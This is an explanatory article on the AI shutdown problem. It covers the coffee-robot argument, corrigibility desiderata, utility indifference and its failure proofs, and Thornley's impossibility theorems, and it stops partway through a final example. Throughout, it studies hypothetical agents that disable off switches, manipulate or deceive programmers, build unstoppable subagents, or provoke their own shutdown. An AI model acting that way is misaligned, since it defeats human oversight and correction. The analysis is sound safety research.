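# Impossibility theorems and equilibrium analyses as measures of progress on AI shutdown

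## The shutdown problem and the two kinds of result

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when instructed, does not try to prevent or cause that instruction, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, including robots and software. Computer scientists and philosophers have worked on the problem since about 2015, largely by describing an agent mathematically and proving what it would do about its own off switch. The hope that an off switch will keep people in control is much older. Alan Turing spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a 1951 radio address. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) opens with a quotation of that passage.

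Programming a weak agent to stop at the press of a button is straightforward, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility*. It becomes difficult when the agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent without a button.

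### Why an agent may have a reason to stay on

The usual explanation of why an agent would take any of those options relies on a standard account of rational choice. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

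The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility maximisation with a choice about whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home scores 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Leaving it therefore averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximiser takes it. If the scores are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, which makes it difficult to choose scores for "shut down" and "do the job".

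None of this requires a machine to have feelings or desires. Many game theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson in defining utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility (Russell 2022, *If We Succeed*). One of these conditions is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

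A maximiser with a job to do has a reason to stay switched on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates this with a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so futures in which someone unplugs it score very low, and preventing that becomes a subgoal. The example is a response to roboticists, who often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. Steve Omohundro, who developed the argument, later reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a nine-year-old nephew followed it easily, while some adults in lecture audiences stood up and screamed.

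The best-known version of the shutdown problem comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell imagined a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes Russell's short form: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

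Suppose, for example, that the robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise. It succeeds 95% of the time if no one switches it off, but there is a 20% chance that someone presses the off switch on the way, which ends the errand. The robot could disable the switch before setting out, but the delay would reduce its chance of success to 90%.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76
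- Disable the switch first: 0.90

The robot disables the switch. Its utility function contains no term for staying on, so the difference in expected utility between disabling the switch and leaving it alone comes entirely from coffee. Leaving it alone would be better only if the chance of a press fell below about 5%, because the delay from disabling it would then lower expected utility by more than the protection raised it.

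An obvious repair is to deduct points for tampering, and in this example any deduction above 0.14 would work. Soares and colleagues consider penalties generally unsatisfactory because they leave the underlying incentive in place. The agent still gains by searching for a way to influence its programmers that the definition of "tampering" misses. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search at all, even if its designers expect the search to fail. If a toaster burned the bread, they argue, nobody would add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

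In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a general version of the argument in the coffee example. Its premise is that self-preservation raises the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. It concludes that agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, and therefore likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects to this inference because an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people prefer, and an action that serves one goal need not serve the whole set. In the coffee example, leaving the switch alone would score higher if the robot also lost more than 0.7 points whenever it overrode someone who reached for the switch.

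Thorstad mainly objects to using this argument to support claims about human extinction. The gap is wider there because a catastrophe would prevent an agent from achieving many of the goals it might have. The objection does not affect the arithmetic, but it does mean that "may have a reason to avoid shutdown" is the safe wording, and that any stronger claim needs a premise about what the agent's utility function contains.

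### Corrigibility and the five desiderata

Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and Soares and colleagues treat it as a small test case for a broader property. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, such an agent:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
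- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the breakage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

That description is too loose for a proof, so they narrow it to a single button. The programmers have a "normal" utility function, a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their own goals, and a separate utility function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function that meets at least five requirements, or desiderata:

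1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the normal utility function.

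Four of the five desiderata concern incentives to do or avoid particular things, so good behaviour alone is not enough to meet them. A machine that is too weak to stop anyone from reaching the button, but would gain by stopping them, fails the second. This follows from the worry about penalties, since the aim is a system that would not resist even if it could.

The third desideratum matters when designers try to satisfy the second by rewarding shutdown. Suppose the coffee robot's designers score a shutdown at 1.2. Leaving the switch alone now has an expected score of 0.76 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.00, which beats the 0.90 from disabling it. But the robot can get 1.2 for certain by pressing the button itself, so it switches itself off and nobody gets coffee. If the robot could not reach the button, the outcome might be worse, because it could gain by deliberately doing harm until its programmers pressed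 the button.

The fourth desideratum is included because a button that stops only the original machine is of little use once that machine has started others. The fifth rules out the trivial solution of a machine that is safe to switch off because it does nothing.

Not everyone accepts this list. Thornley uses three conditions, none specifically about subagents: shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to turn it off. Soares and colleagues write that they are not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails, and their five desiderata omit part of their own broader definition, such as the tendency to repair a broken button. They also say that they do not expect anyone to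 use these methods to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents. A design could meet all five desiderata and still fall short of corrigibility, and a reader who rejects one of them should give less weight to a proof that some design violates it.

### Two standards of success

Once the requirements are stated, one way to make progress is to test designs against them. A researcher writes down a complete utility function, derives what an agent maximising it would do, and looks for a situation in which that behaviour breaks a requirement. Finding one gives a failure proof, which shows that the design violates a particular desideratum in that situation. Soares and colleagues test several designs this way, including utility indifference, which adds a compensating term so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. They say beforehand that their attempts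 will prove unsatisfactory but will "fail in enlightening ways", and they end without a design that meets all five desiderata. By this standard, a paper can succeed without a working design, provided that it shows exactly where its designs fail and why.

The other standard uses terms from game theory. A game is any situation in which at least one party has to anticipate what another will do in order to choose well. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which a player might have to choose, and a payoff is the utility a player receives at the end. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, given the other players' strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or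 if both keep right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply these tools to an informal dispute about whether an AI would have a reason to resist shutdown if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Some commentators had argued that it would not, and Omohundro and Russell had argued that it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a formal decision problem, solve it, and vary its parameters to see how the machine's behaviour changes. In their off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what a human wants can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide. They prove that if she chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks its planned action could either help or harm her. Success here means presenting a model in which the machine's best choice is to leave the switch to the human.

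The models differ in how they treat the press. In the coffee calculation above, a press arrives with a fixed probability and gives no information about whether the coffee was a good idea. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision depends on what the action is worth to her, so a press is evidence that the robot was about to do something she would regret. The switch is therefore useful to a robot whose goal is to serve her. Soares and colleagues instead want the press to work as a command, even when the agent's normal utility function is wrong and the agent has no doubts about it.

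The usual labels for the two kinds of result, "impossibility theorems" and "equilibrium analyses", are loose, so the wording of each theorem is a better guide than its label. Strictly, an impossibility theorem rules out every design of some general kind, whereas Soares and colleagues prove results about particular utility functions and then write only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination will work. In their main theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the human's rational policy as given and derive the robot's best reply to it, which is closer to a best-response result than to a full equilibrium analysis. Other theorems fit the labels better, and some fit neither, such as proofs that a design meets stated requirements under stated conditions.

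One kind of result proves that a design violates a desideratum, and the other proves that deference is optimal in a model. Either proof can be correct and still leave a reader unsure what it justifies believing that was not justified before.

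## Proving that a design fails: utility indifference against five desiderata

Soares and colleagues chose to study a shutdown button because it shows the problems of corrigibility "in miniature", in a model small enough to analyse completely. They think the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning will probably look nothing like theirs, but they hope to carry over an understanding of where bad incentives come from. Proving that a design fails can count as progress because the proof provides some of this understanding. It traces the bad behaviour to a particular term in a formula, so whoever designs the next version knows which term to change.

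Proofs also reveal faults that people miss. In *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014), the forum post that announced the paper, Nate Soares told a reader that the team had needed "a little while" to notice one of the two serious faults in its design, even though the formula was two lines long and they were searching it for faults. The team also thought a fault of this kind could settle whether to give up on a project or a method, since they considered a failure to produce corrigible agents reason enough to do so.

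### A model with three steps

In the model, the agent acts twice, and the programmers decide about the button in between.

1. The agent takes a first action from a finite set.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation that includes which of these happened.
3. The agent takes a second action, and shutting down is one of the options.

The agent assigns a probability to each possible observation given each first action. It can therefore work out how its first action changes the chance that the button is pressed later, and this dependence causes the problem.

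The agent's utility may depend on the first action, the observation and the second action. The agent plans backwards. For each combination of first action and observation, it finds the second action with the highest utility. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given those second actions. N is the programmers' normal utility function, S is the one that rewards shutting down, and U is the function that combines them.

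### Choosing a fixed payoff for shutdown

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. S assigns a fixed payoff c to shutting down after a press and a lower payoff to any other response. The agent then shuts down after every press, whatever the value of c, so the first desideratum holds. The problem lies in how the agent behaves before the press.

Suppose it has three possible first actions:

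- The default action is worth 10 under N if no press follows, and the probability of a press is 0.5.
- The preventing action is worth 9, because the agent spends some effort on talking the programmers out of it, and the probability of a press falls to 0.1.
- The causing action is also worth 9, because the agent spends some effort on provoking them, and the probability of a press rises to 0.9.

The expected utilities are:

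- Default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- Preventing: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- Causing: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

Preventing beats the default when 3.1 > 0.4c, so when c is below 7.75. Causing beats it when 0.4c > 4.1, so when c is above 10.25.

| Payoff for shutting down | Default | Preventing | Causing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Prevents the press |
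| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Takes the default action |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Causes the press |

Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper state this in general terms. If an action is slightly worse under N but lowers the chance of a press, the agent has a reason to take it when the payoff is below some threshold (Theorem 1). If an action is worse under N but raises the chance of a press, the agent has a reason to take it when the payoff is above some threshold (Theorem 2). Soares and colleagues are careful about calling such actions manipulative, because an agent that takes extra steps to make a subagent stoppable may reassure its programmers and so lower the chance of a press, which nobody would object to.

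In this example, any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. If the agent loses k units of utility by manipulating, instead of 1, and the probabilities stay the same, the safe window runs from 10 − 2.25k to 10 + 0.25k. At k = 0.01, that is 9.9775 to 10.0025. The window extends further below 10 than above it because the agent bears the loss only when no press follows, which happens nine times in ten after the preventing action and one time in ten after the causing action. As k shrinks, the window closes around 10, the value of carrying on. A more persuasive agent loses less by manipulating, so a payoff that works for a clumsy agent can fail for a more persuasive one with the same utility function.

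### The correction term

Setting the payoff at 10 works only if the designers know that carrying on is worth 10, and only while that stays true. An agent that wins the lottery, in Soares and colleagues' example, then expects much more from carrying on, which gives it a reason to prevent a button press. If its prospects collapse instead, it has a reason to cause one. A fixed payoff also takes no account of the agent's earlier actions. If the original machine halts after launching a successor that nobody can stop, S should give that outcome a low score, so S has to depend on the first action as well as the second.

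Utility indifference deals with changing prospects by letting the agent's own expectations set the compensation. If nobody presses the button, U equals N. If somebody does, U equals S plus a correction term f, which depends on the first action. The designers choose f so that, for every first action a, the agent expects the same utility in both cases:

E[N | no press, a] = E[S | press, a] + f(a)

Here E[N | no press, a] means the expected value of N after action a, counting only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Rearranging gives:

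f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The first part is a bonus that compensates the agent for everything it would have achieved without a press, which removes the incentive to prevent one. The second is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to get from S, which removes the incentive to cause a press.

We can calculate f even though the expectations that define it depend on what the agent will do at the third step, which depends on U, which contains f. By the third step the agent has already taken its first action, so f is a constant, and adding the same constant to every option does not change their ranking. After a press, the agent therefore picks whichever option is best under S, whatever the value of f.

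If shutting down is worth 1 under S in the earlier example with three actions, then f for the default action is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press gives the agent 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. For the preventing and causing actions, f is 9 − 1 = 8, so each is worth 9 with or without a press. The agent therefore takes the default action, whatever the probability of a press.

Soares and colleagues prove three results about this design.

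- Theorem 3: after a press, the agent acts like a maximiser of S.
- Theorem 4: before the observation, the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected N given no press. It will not give up any of that value, however little, to change the probability of a press.
- Theorem 5: the agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of N would if it believed that nobody was going to press the button. If nobody does, it carries on maximising N.

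Given these results, the design meets the first desideratum and, on a suitable reading of "otherwise", the fifth. It also seems to meet the second and third, because the agent no longer gains from the manipulative actions that made the fixed payoff fail.

### Subagents that nobody can stop

The design fails the fourth desideratum completely. The proof is one line long and follows from Theorem 4. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project, for which it will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, which would take a little extra time and computing power.

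Suppose that the expected value of N is 9.99 with machines that can be stopped and 10 with machines that ignore the button. Suppose also that, after a press, S is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going.

- Stoppable machinery: f = 9.99 − 0 = 9.99, so a press is worth 0 + 9.99 = 9.99.
- Unstoppable machinery: f = 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10.

The agent builds the unstoppable machinery to gain 0.01. Theorem 6 generalises the example. Whenever one first action is better under N and another is better under S, the agent takes the one that is better under N, no matter how small its advantage or how large the loss under S. Making the penalty harsher has no effect, because the compensation grows by the same amount. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on an explanatory wiki, traces the fault to the minus sign before the shutdown utility and derives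 the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports a similar failure for a cruder form of indifference in a different model. When the agent shuts down, it receives whatever it expected to get once it had reached a state in which a human could press the button. It can still gain by avoiding those states or by turning itself into an agent that has no button.

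The problem extends beyond subagents. A reader of Soares's post described programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled arm, and an agent that takes the arm apart because it needs the metal. The agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown, but nobody can shut it down any more. Soares replied that this was exactly the problem in Theorem 6. An agent can destroy the means of shutting it down through indifference alone, arguably without breaking any rule against giving it an incentive to prevent a press.

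### Pressing the button on bad news

The other serious fault is less obvious. Under Theorem 4, the agent ranks first actions by expected N given no press, and it can raise that number without making anything go better, just by arranging for the bad outcomes to coincide with a press.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent under N if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

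- Watching: half of the cases without a press are heads, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Building the arm: every case without a press is heads, so the expected utility is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm, which violates the third desideratum. The coin still lands tails half the time, but then the arm presses the button and the agent receives 10 from the correction term, the same amount it expected in the cases without a press. By the reverse reasoning, the agent also violates the second desideratum. If an arm that presses the button on heads is already in place, the agent gains by removing it.

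Theorem 4 is still true here. It guarantees that the agent won't sacrifice expected N given no press to change the chance of a press. The earlier manipulative actions failed because they lowered expected N given no press, but the arm raises it.

This problem gets worse as the outcome the agent hopes for becomes less likely. Suppose the agent can do its job reliably for 10, or abandon it for a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 11 and is otherwise worth 0. If it also arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, the ticket is worth 11 by its own calculation. It therefore takes the ticket, and 999,999 times in a million it has itself shut down with the job undone. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing harm whenever it is disappointed, in order to provoke a press. If it expects the programmers to press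 the button in response to what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers.

Arbital describes a design that behaves this way without a correction term. The agent gives N a fixed weight of 0.75 and S a fixed weight of 0.25, as if the probability of a press were always 25%. When an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, this agent commits itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, as though that would lower the chance of a strike to 25%.

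Soares and colleagues compare the fault to a standard criticism of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. The philosopher David Lewis called the result "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might do better to reason about what would happen if the button were in a different state, and leave that for future work.

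Readers took up the suggestion in the comments on the 2014 post, and one proposed giving N and S fixed weights whether or not the button is pressed. The function that does not apply would be replaced by the best score possible under it after the same observation. If the button is pressed after tails, the agent is then credited only with the best score possible under N after tails, which is 0, so the arm gains nothing. The loss from unstoppable machinery also counts in every case, so the agent has a reason to keep its machinery stoppable. Soares restated the proposal in terms of an imagined intervention on the button and wrote that it seemed to meet all the desiderata, though the team was "not too confident in it yet".

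Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's coauthors, then found a flaw in this repair. Suppose a press is certain and somebody offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of N now and receives 2 units if the observation does not count as a press. The agent will lose 1 unit, but its utility includes what N would have been if the same observation had not counted as a press, and in that case the deal yields −1 + 2 = +1. The agent therefore accepts, and Soares agreed that anyone could blackmail it in this way. The exchange is decent evidence for the method, because a small calculation exposed the weakness of a plausible repair before anybody had to build the agent.

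### Armstrong's own versions

The idea of compensating an agent for its own shutdown is older than the 2015 paper. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. Before defecting, a very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would most likely skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

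Armstrong attached the compensation to a random event that the AI cannot influence, such as a quantum measurement that almost always lets the detonation go ahead. His method groups possible worlds by their history up to that event. Within each group, it shifts the utility of the worlds with an explosion so that their average utility equals that of the worlds without one. He proved that the event's probability then has no effect on the AI's decisions before the event.

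In the 2015 formula, the correction depends only on the agent's first action, so it averages over everything the agent might observe afterwards, including how the coin lands. Armstrong's formula groups worlds by history, so it compares a world in which the coin has already landed tails only with other such worlds. Shutdown after tails is worth 0, and the arm gains nothing. *Forum digest: corrigibility, utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) acknowledges that the paper does not exactly reflect Armstrong's approach, which avoids the problem as the paper states it. The digest adds that his approach still amounts to shifting the agent's probabilities, which still makes the agent "do stupid things".

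*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extended the technique from explosions to changes of goal. A signal telling the agent to switch utility functions passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of permanently blocking it. When the signal arrives, the agent adopts the new function, minus the utility it expected from that function, plus the utility it would have expected from the old one if the process had blocked the signal. This penalty and bonus are the same as those in the 2015 correction term.

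Until the signal arrives, the agent acts as if the signal could not get through. Armstrong had considered giving the AI the belief that nobody would ever press the button, but rejected the idea because that belief is hard to define in basic terms and because planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. Changing the agent's values instead leaves its beliefs accurate, but it still bets as if the signal could not get through. For example, it would accept a wager that pays 1 if the process blocks the signal and loses 1,000 if the signal gets through, even when the chance of a block is one in a million.

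Soares and colleagues mention these bad gambles but say that Armstrong's version avoids the subagent failure. Armstrong is more cautious in his published paper. In a footnote, he lists among the open issues that the agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might create subagents without it, and he suggests in the main text that a small tweak may resolve these issues. One of his lemmas shows that the agent is indifferent among actions that affect only how well its future goals are achieved, and he notes that it would sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a tiny gain now. Such an agent has no reason to accept any loss to make a subagent stoppable, so the published version doesn't appear to avoid the subagent failure. Soares and colleagues cited the paper before it was published, which may explain the discrepancy.

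Armstrong had raised a similar worry in his 2010 report. He expected a self-improving AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but warned that this would not happen automatically and that keeping such a system indifferent would take great care.

### What the 2015 paper proves

None of the six theorems rules out every solution to the shutdown problem. Theorems 1 and 2 show that some fixed payoffs are too low and others too high when a suitable manipulative action is available. Theorems 3 to 5 are positive results about one formula, and Theorem 6 is a negative result about it. The coin and the arm are a counterexample to that formula. It remains a conjecture that no simple combination of N and S will work.

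The conjecture is hard to turn into a theorem. Benja Fallenstein, another of the paper's authors, tried to find out whether more complicated combinations of the two functions could avoid the problem, but according to the forum digest, the question "isn't quite well-formed". Suppose the agent must act, before any press, exactly like a maximiser of N that assumes no press will come. That requirement fixes its choices, so every utility function that satisfies it trivially has the same faults. A looser requirement would have to be specified, and no proof can settle which version is acceptable. Later theorems about whole classes of agents, such as Thornley's, start from conditions on preferences instead. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* does the same, and shows that a weak form of indifference conflicts with consistently making sensible bets.

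A design that fails in one situation may also work in others. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that utility indifference gives safe shutdown behaviour under four conditions:

- The first actions that look best on the assumption of no shutdown request leave the human ready to request shutdown whenever it is needed.
- Those actions also leave the agent some way to obey.
- Every instruction has some chance of arriving.
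- Shutting the agent down never leaves the human worse off on average than a neutral baseline.

If all four conditions hold and the penalty for ignoring a request is large enough, the agent obeys every request that arises. These are strong assumptions, because requiring that the agent can still obey rules out the construction machinery, and requiring that the human stays ready to intervene rules out successful deception.

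Carey and Everitt also show what happens without the condition on the human. In their example, an AI can manipulate an operator who is equally likely to want it shut down or left running. Manipulation earns the AI extra reward if no shutdown request arrives, which is the only case that matters to an indifferent agent at that point. Indifference removes one motive for interfering with the operator but leaves this one, so the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction results. The operator sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, so their expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if they had shut the AI down at the start.

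### Whether the requirements are at fault

Someone who accepts all six theorems can still conclude that the list of requirements is at fault. Soares and colleagues call their desiderata intuitive, and report a tension between the fourth and the fifth that raises doubts about how to formalise them. The fourth requires the agent to keep its subagents stoppable, while the fifth requires it to maximise N otherwise. In the construction example, using stoppable machinery lowers utility under N by 0.01. If "otherwise" means "at all times before a press", the agent must not accept even that loss, so no design can also satisfy the fourth desideratum in that situation. If it means "once the other four requirements are satisfied", the contradiction disappears, but the designers have to say how much utility the agent should give up.

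In a footnote, Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use vast resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. The agent should therefore be willing to sacrifice some utility under N to preserve that behaviour, but not all of it, and the desiderata do not specify how much. Theorem 6 can be read as showing both that utility indifference makes the agent unwilling to sacrifice any, which almost nobody would want, and that exact maximisation of N before a press was the wrong thing to ask for.

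The shutdown utility function, S, has a similar gap. The theorems take it as given, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it immediately let go of its machinery. If it first had to dismantle everything it had built, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days. They conclude that there is "some question about exactly which behaviors should be incentivized".

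How much this weakens the failure proofs depends on which requirement one doubts. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown and asks for good shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances, so an agent that builds an arm to switch itself off on tails need not violate Thorstad's requirements. Carey and Everitt's definition of safe shutdown behaviour also allows more shutdown requests than necessary. But an agent that removes an arm that would have pressed the button on heads is preventing a press, which Thornley's list, Thorstad's list and the original five desiderata all ban. The subagent failure is similarly robust. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped too, so an agent that builds unstoppable machinery fails by their definition, even though they judge agents by behaviour rather than incentives.

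Researchers have also kept using the five desiderata since first applying them to utility indifference. Nayebi (2026) defines corrigibility with a paraphrase of them, and later designers have evaluated their own work against them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that satisfy all five, plus a sixth that the paper adds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a construction that satisfies the first, second, third and fifth, but needs a separate extension to deal with subagents.

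## Theorems about whole classes of agents

The failure proofs for utility indifference concern one formula, so a designer can respond by changing the formula. A theorem about a whole class of agents is harder to get around this way, because it shows that every agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves in an unwanted way, however its designers built it. Elliott Thornley proves three such theorems in *The shutdown problem*, published online in 2024 and in the 2025 volume of *Philosophical Studies*.

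Thornley's agent has already finished training, and it doesn't need a utility function. It has probabilistic beliefs and preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible trajectories (full sequences of states and actions). When the agent doesn't prefer either of two lotteries, it may be indifferent, in which case it would prefer whichever one was slightly improved, or it may have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement. For example, someone torn between careers in law and music might still be torn after the law firm offers an extra £100 a year. Expected utility maximisers have no preferential gaps, so this framework covers more kinds of agent than the 2015 theorems did.

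### The First Theorem: acting on a preference about the button

The First Theorem applies in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent has three possible actions:

- Leave: it leaves the button alone, and humans control whether anyone presses it.
- Prevent: it tries to stop a press, which lowers the probability of one.
- Cause: it tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability of one.

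The actions affect nothing except this probability. If the agent is still running afterwards, its prospects are the same whichever action it took.

The theorem has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get one step later, and judges its present actions accordingly.
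3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
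6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, instead of Y, to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome where the button isn't pressed, and Cause if it prefers the outcome where the button is pressed.

To see why, suppose the agent prefers to keep running and the probability of a press is 0.1 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 0.9 after Cause. The three outcomes with a press differ only in what the agent tried to do to the button, so conditions 3 and 4 make the agent indifferent among them. The same is true of the three outcomes without a press. Together with Transitivity, this reduces the six outcomes to two, running and shutting down. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as a 90% chance of running, Leave as a 50% chance and Cause as a 10% chance. By Better Chances, it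 prefers Prevent, however weak its preference for running.

Thorstad restates Better Chances so that better odds only have to be at least as good as worse ones. That version is too weak to prove the theorem, because an agent that cared only about certainties could satisfy it and still be indifferent between a 90% chance and a 10% chance. Besides the six conditions, the proof assumes that the agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one, which connects its preferences to its behaviour.

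If the agent has no preference between running and shutting down, it also has no preference among the three actions, and the theorem predicts no manipulation. But such an agent may still manipulate the button outside this setting. In Soares and colleagues' coin example, the arm changed which outcomes coincided with a press, which the definition of a shutdown-influencing state rules out.

### The Second Theorem: why indifference is hard to arrange

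The First Theorem would not be a problem for an agent that never had a preference about the button, but the Second Theorem limits how often a useful agent can lack one. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. If an agent that satisfies these conditions lacks a preference between X and Y, then it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X, and it prefers Y to Z whenever it prefers X to Z. This is because an agent without gaps must be indifferent between X and Y, and Transitivity then requires it to rank Z the same way against both.

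Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory is either short, ending early in shutdown, or long, and in either case it can discover between 0 and 5 facts. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one. It must then prefer 3 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short one. It can't be indifferent between the short trajectory and both long ones, because it would then be indifferent between 2 facts and 3 in a long trajectory. For each short trajectory, the agent can therefore lack a preference with respect to at most one long trajectory, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in at least 30. The proportion of pairs without a preference falls as the agent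 makes finer distinctions. With 0 to 100 facts, it can lack a preference in at most 101 of 10,201 pairs, or about 1%.

The theorem proves this only for agents with these exact preferences. Thornley calls the example "unduly precise", since a useful agent only has to prefer more facts by and large. The further claim that useful agents will often try to prevent or cause a button press depends on two judgements. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that a useful agent must have many preferences among trajectories of the same length. The second is that the agent will often face choices between trajectories it doesn't rank equally. The figure of 30 in 36 is a count of pairs, so it doesn't measure how likely the agent is to face them. The second judgement is still plausible for a fact-finding agent, because more running time nearly always means more facts. It is less plausible for an agent whose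 job will be finished before anyone is likely to press the button.

### The Third Theorem: what a patient agent will pay

In practice, interfering with a shutdown button takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its job, which might deter it. The Third Theorem addresses this possibility. It assumes that a number measures how well the agent does at each step, and that only these numbers and the timing of shutdown matter to the agent. It also assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity. Finally, it assumes that the agent is patient, meaning that it sometimes accepts less now for more later, and sometimes turns down a gain now to avoid a larger loss later.

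In Thornley's example, the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. It is also indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more step in which it discovers nothing. Its preferences then line up as follows:

- It prefers 0 facts, then 101, then shutdown to 50 facts, then 0, then shutdown.
- It is indifferent between 50 facts, then 0, then shutdown and 50 facts followed at once by shutdown.
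- So it prefers 0 facts, then 101, then shutdown to 50 facts followed at once by shutdown.

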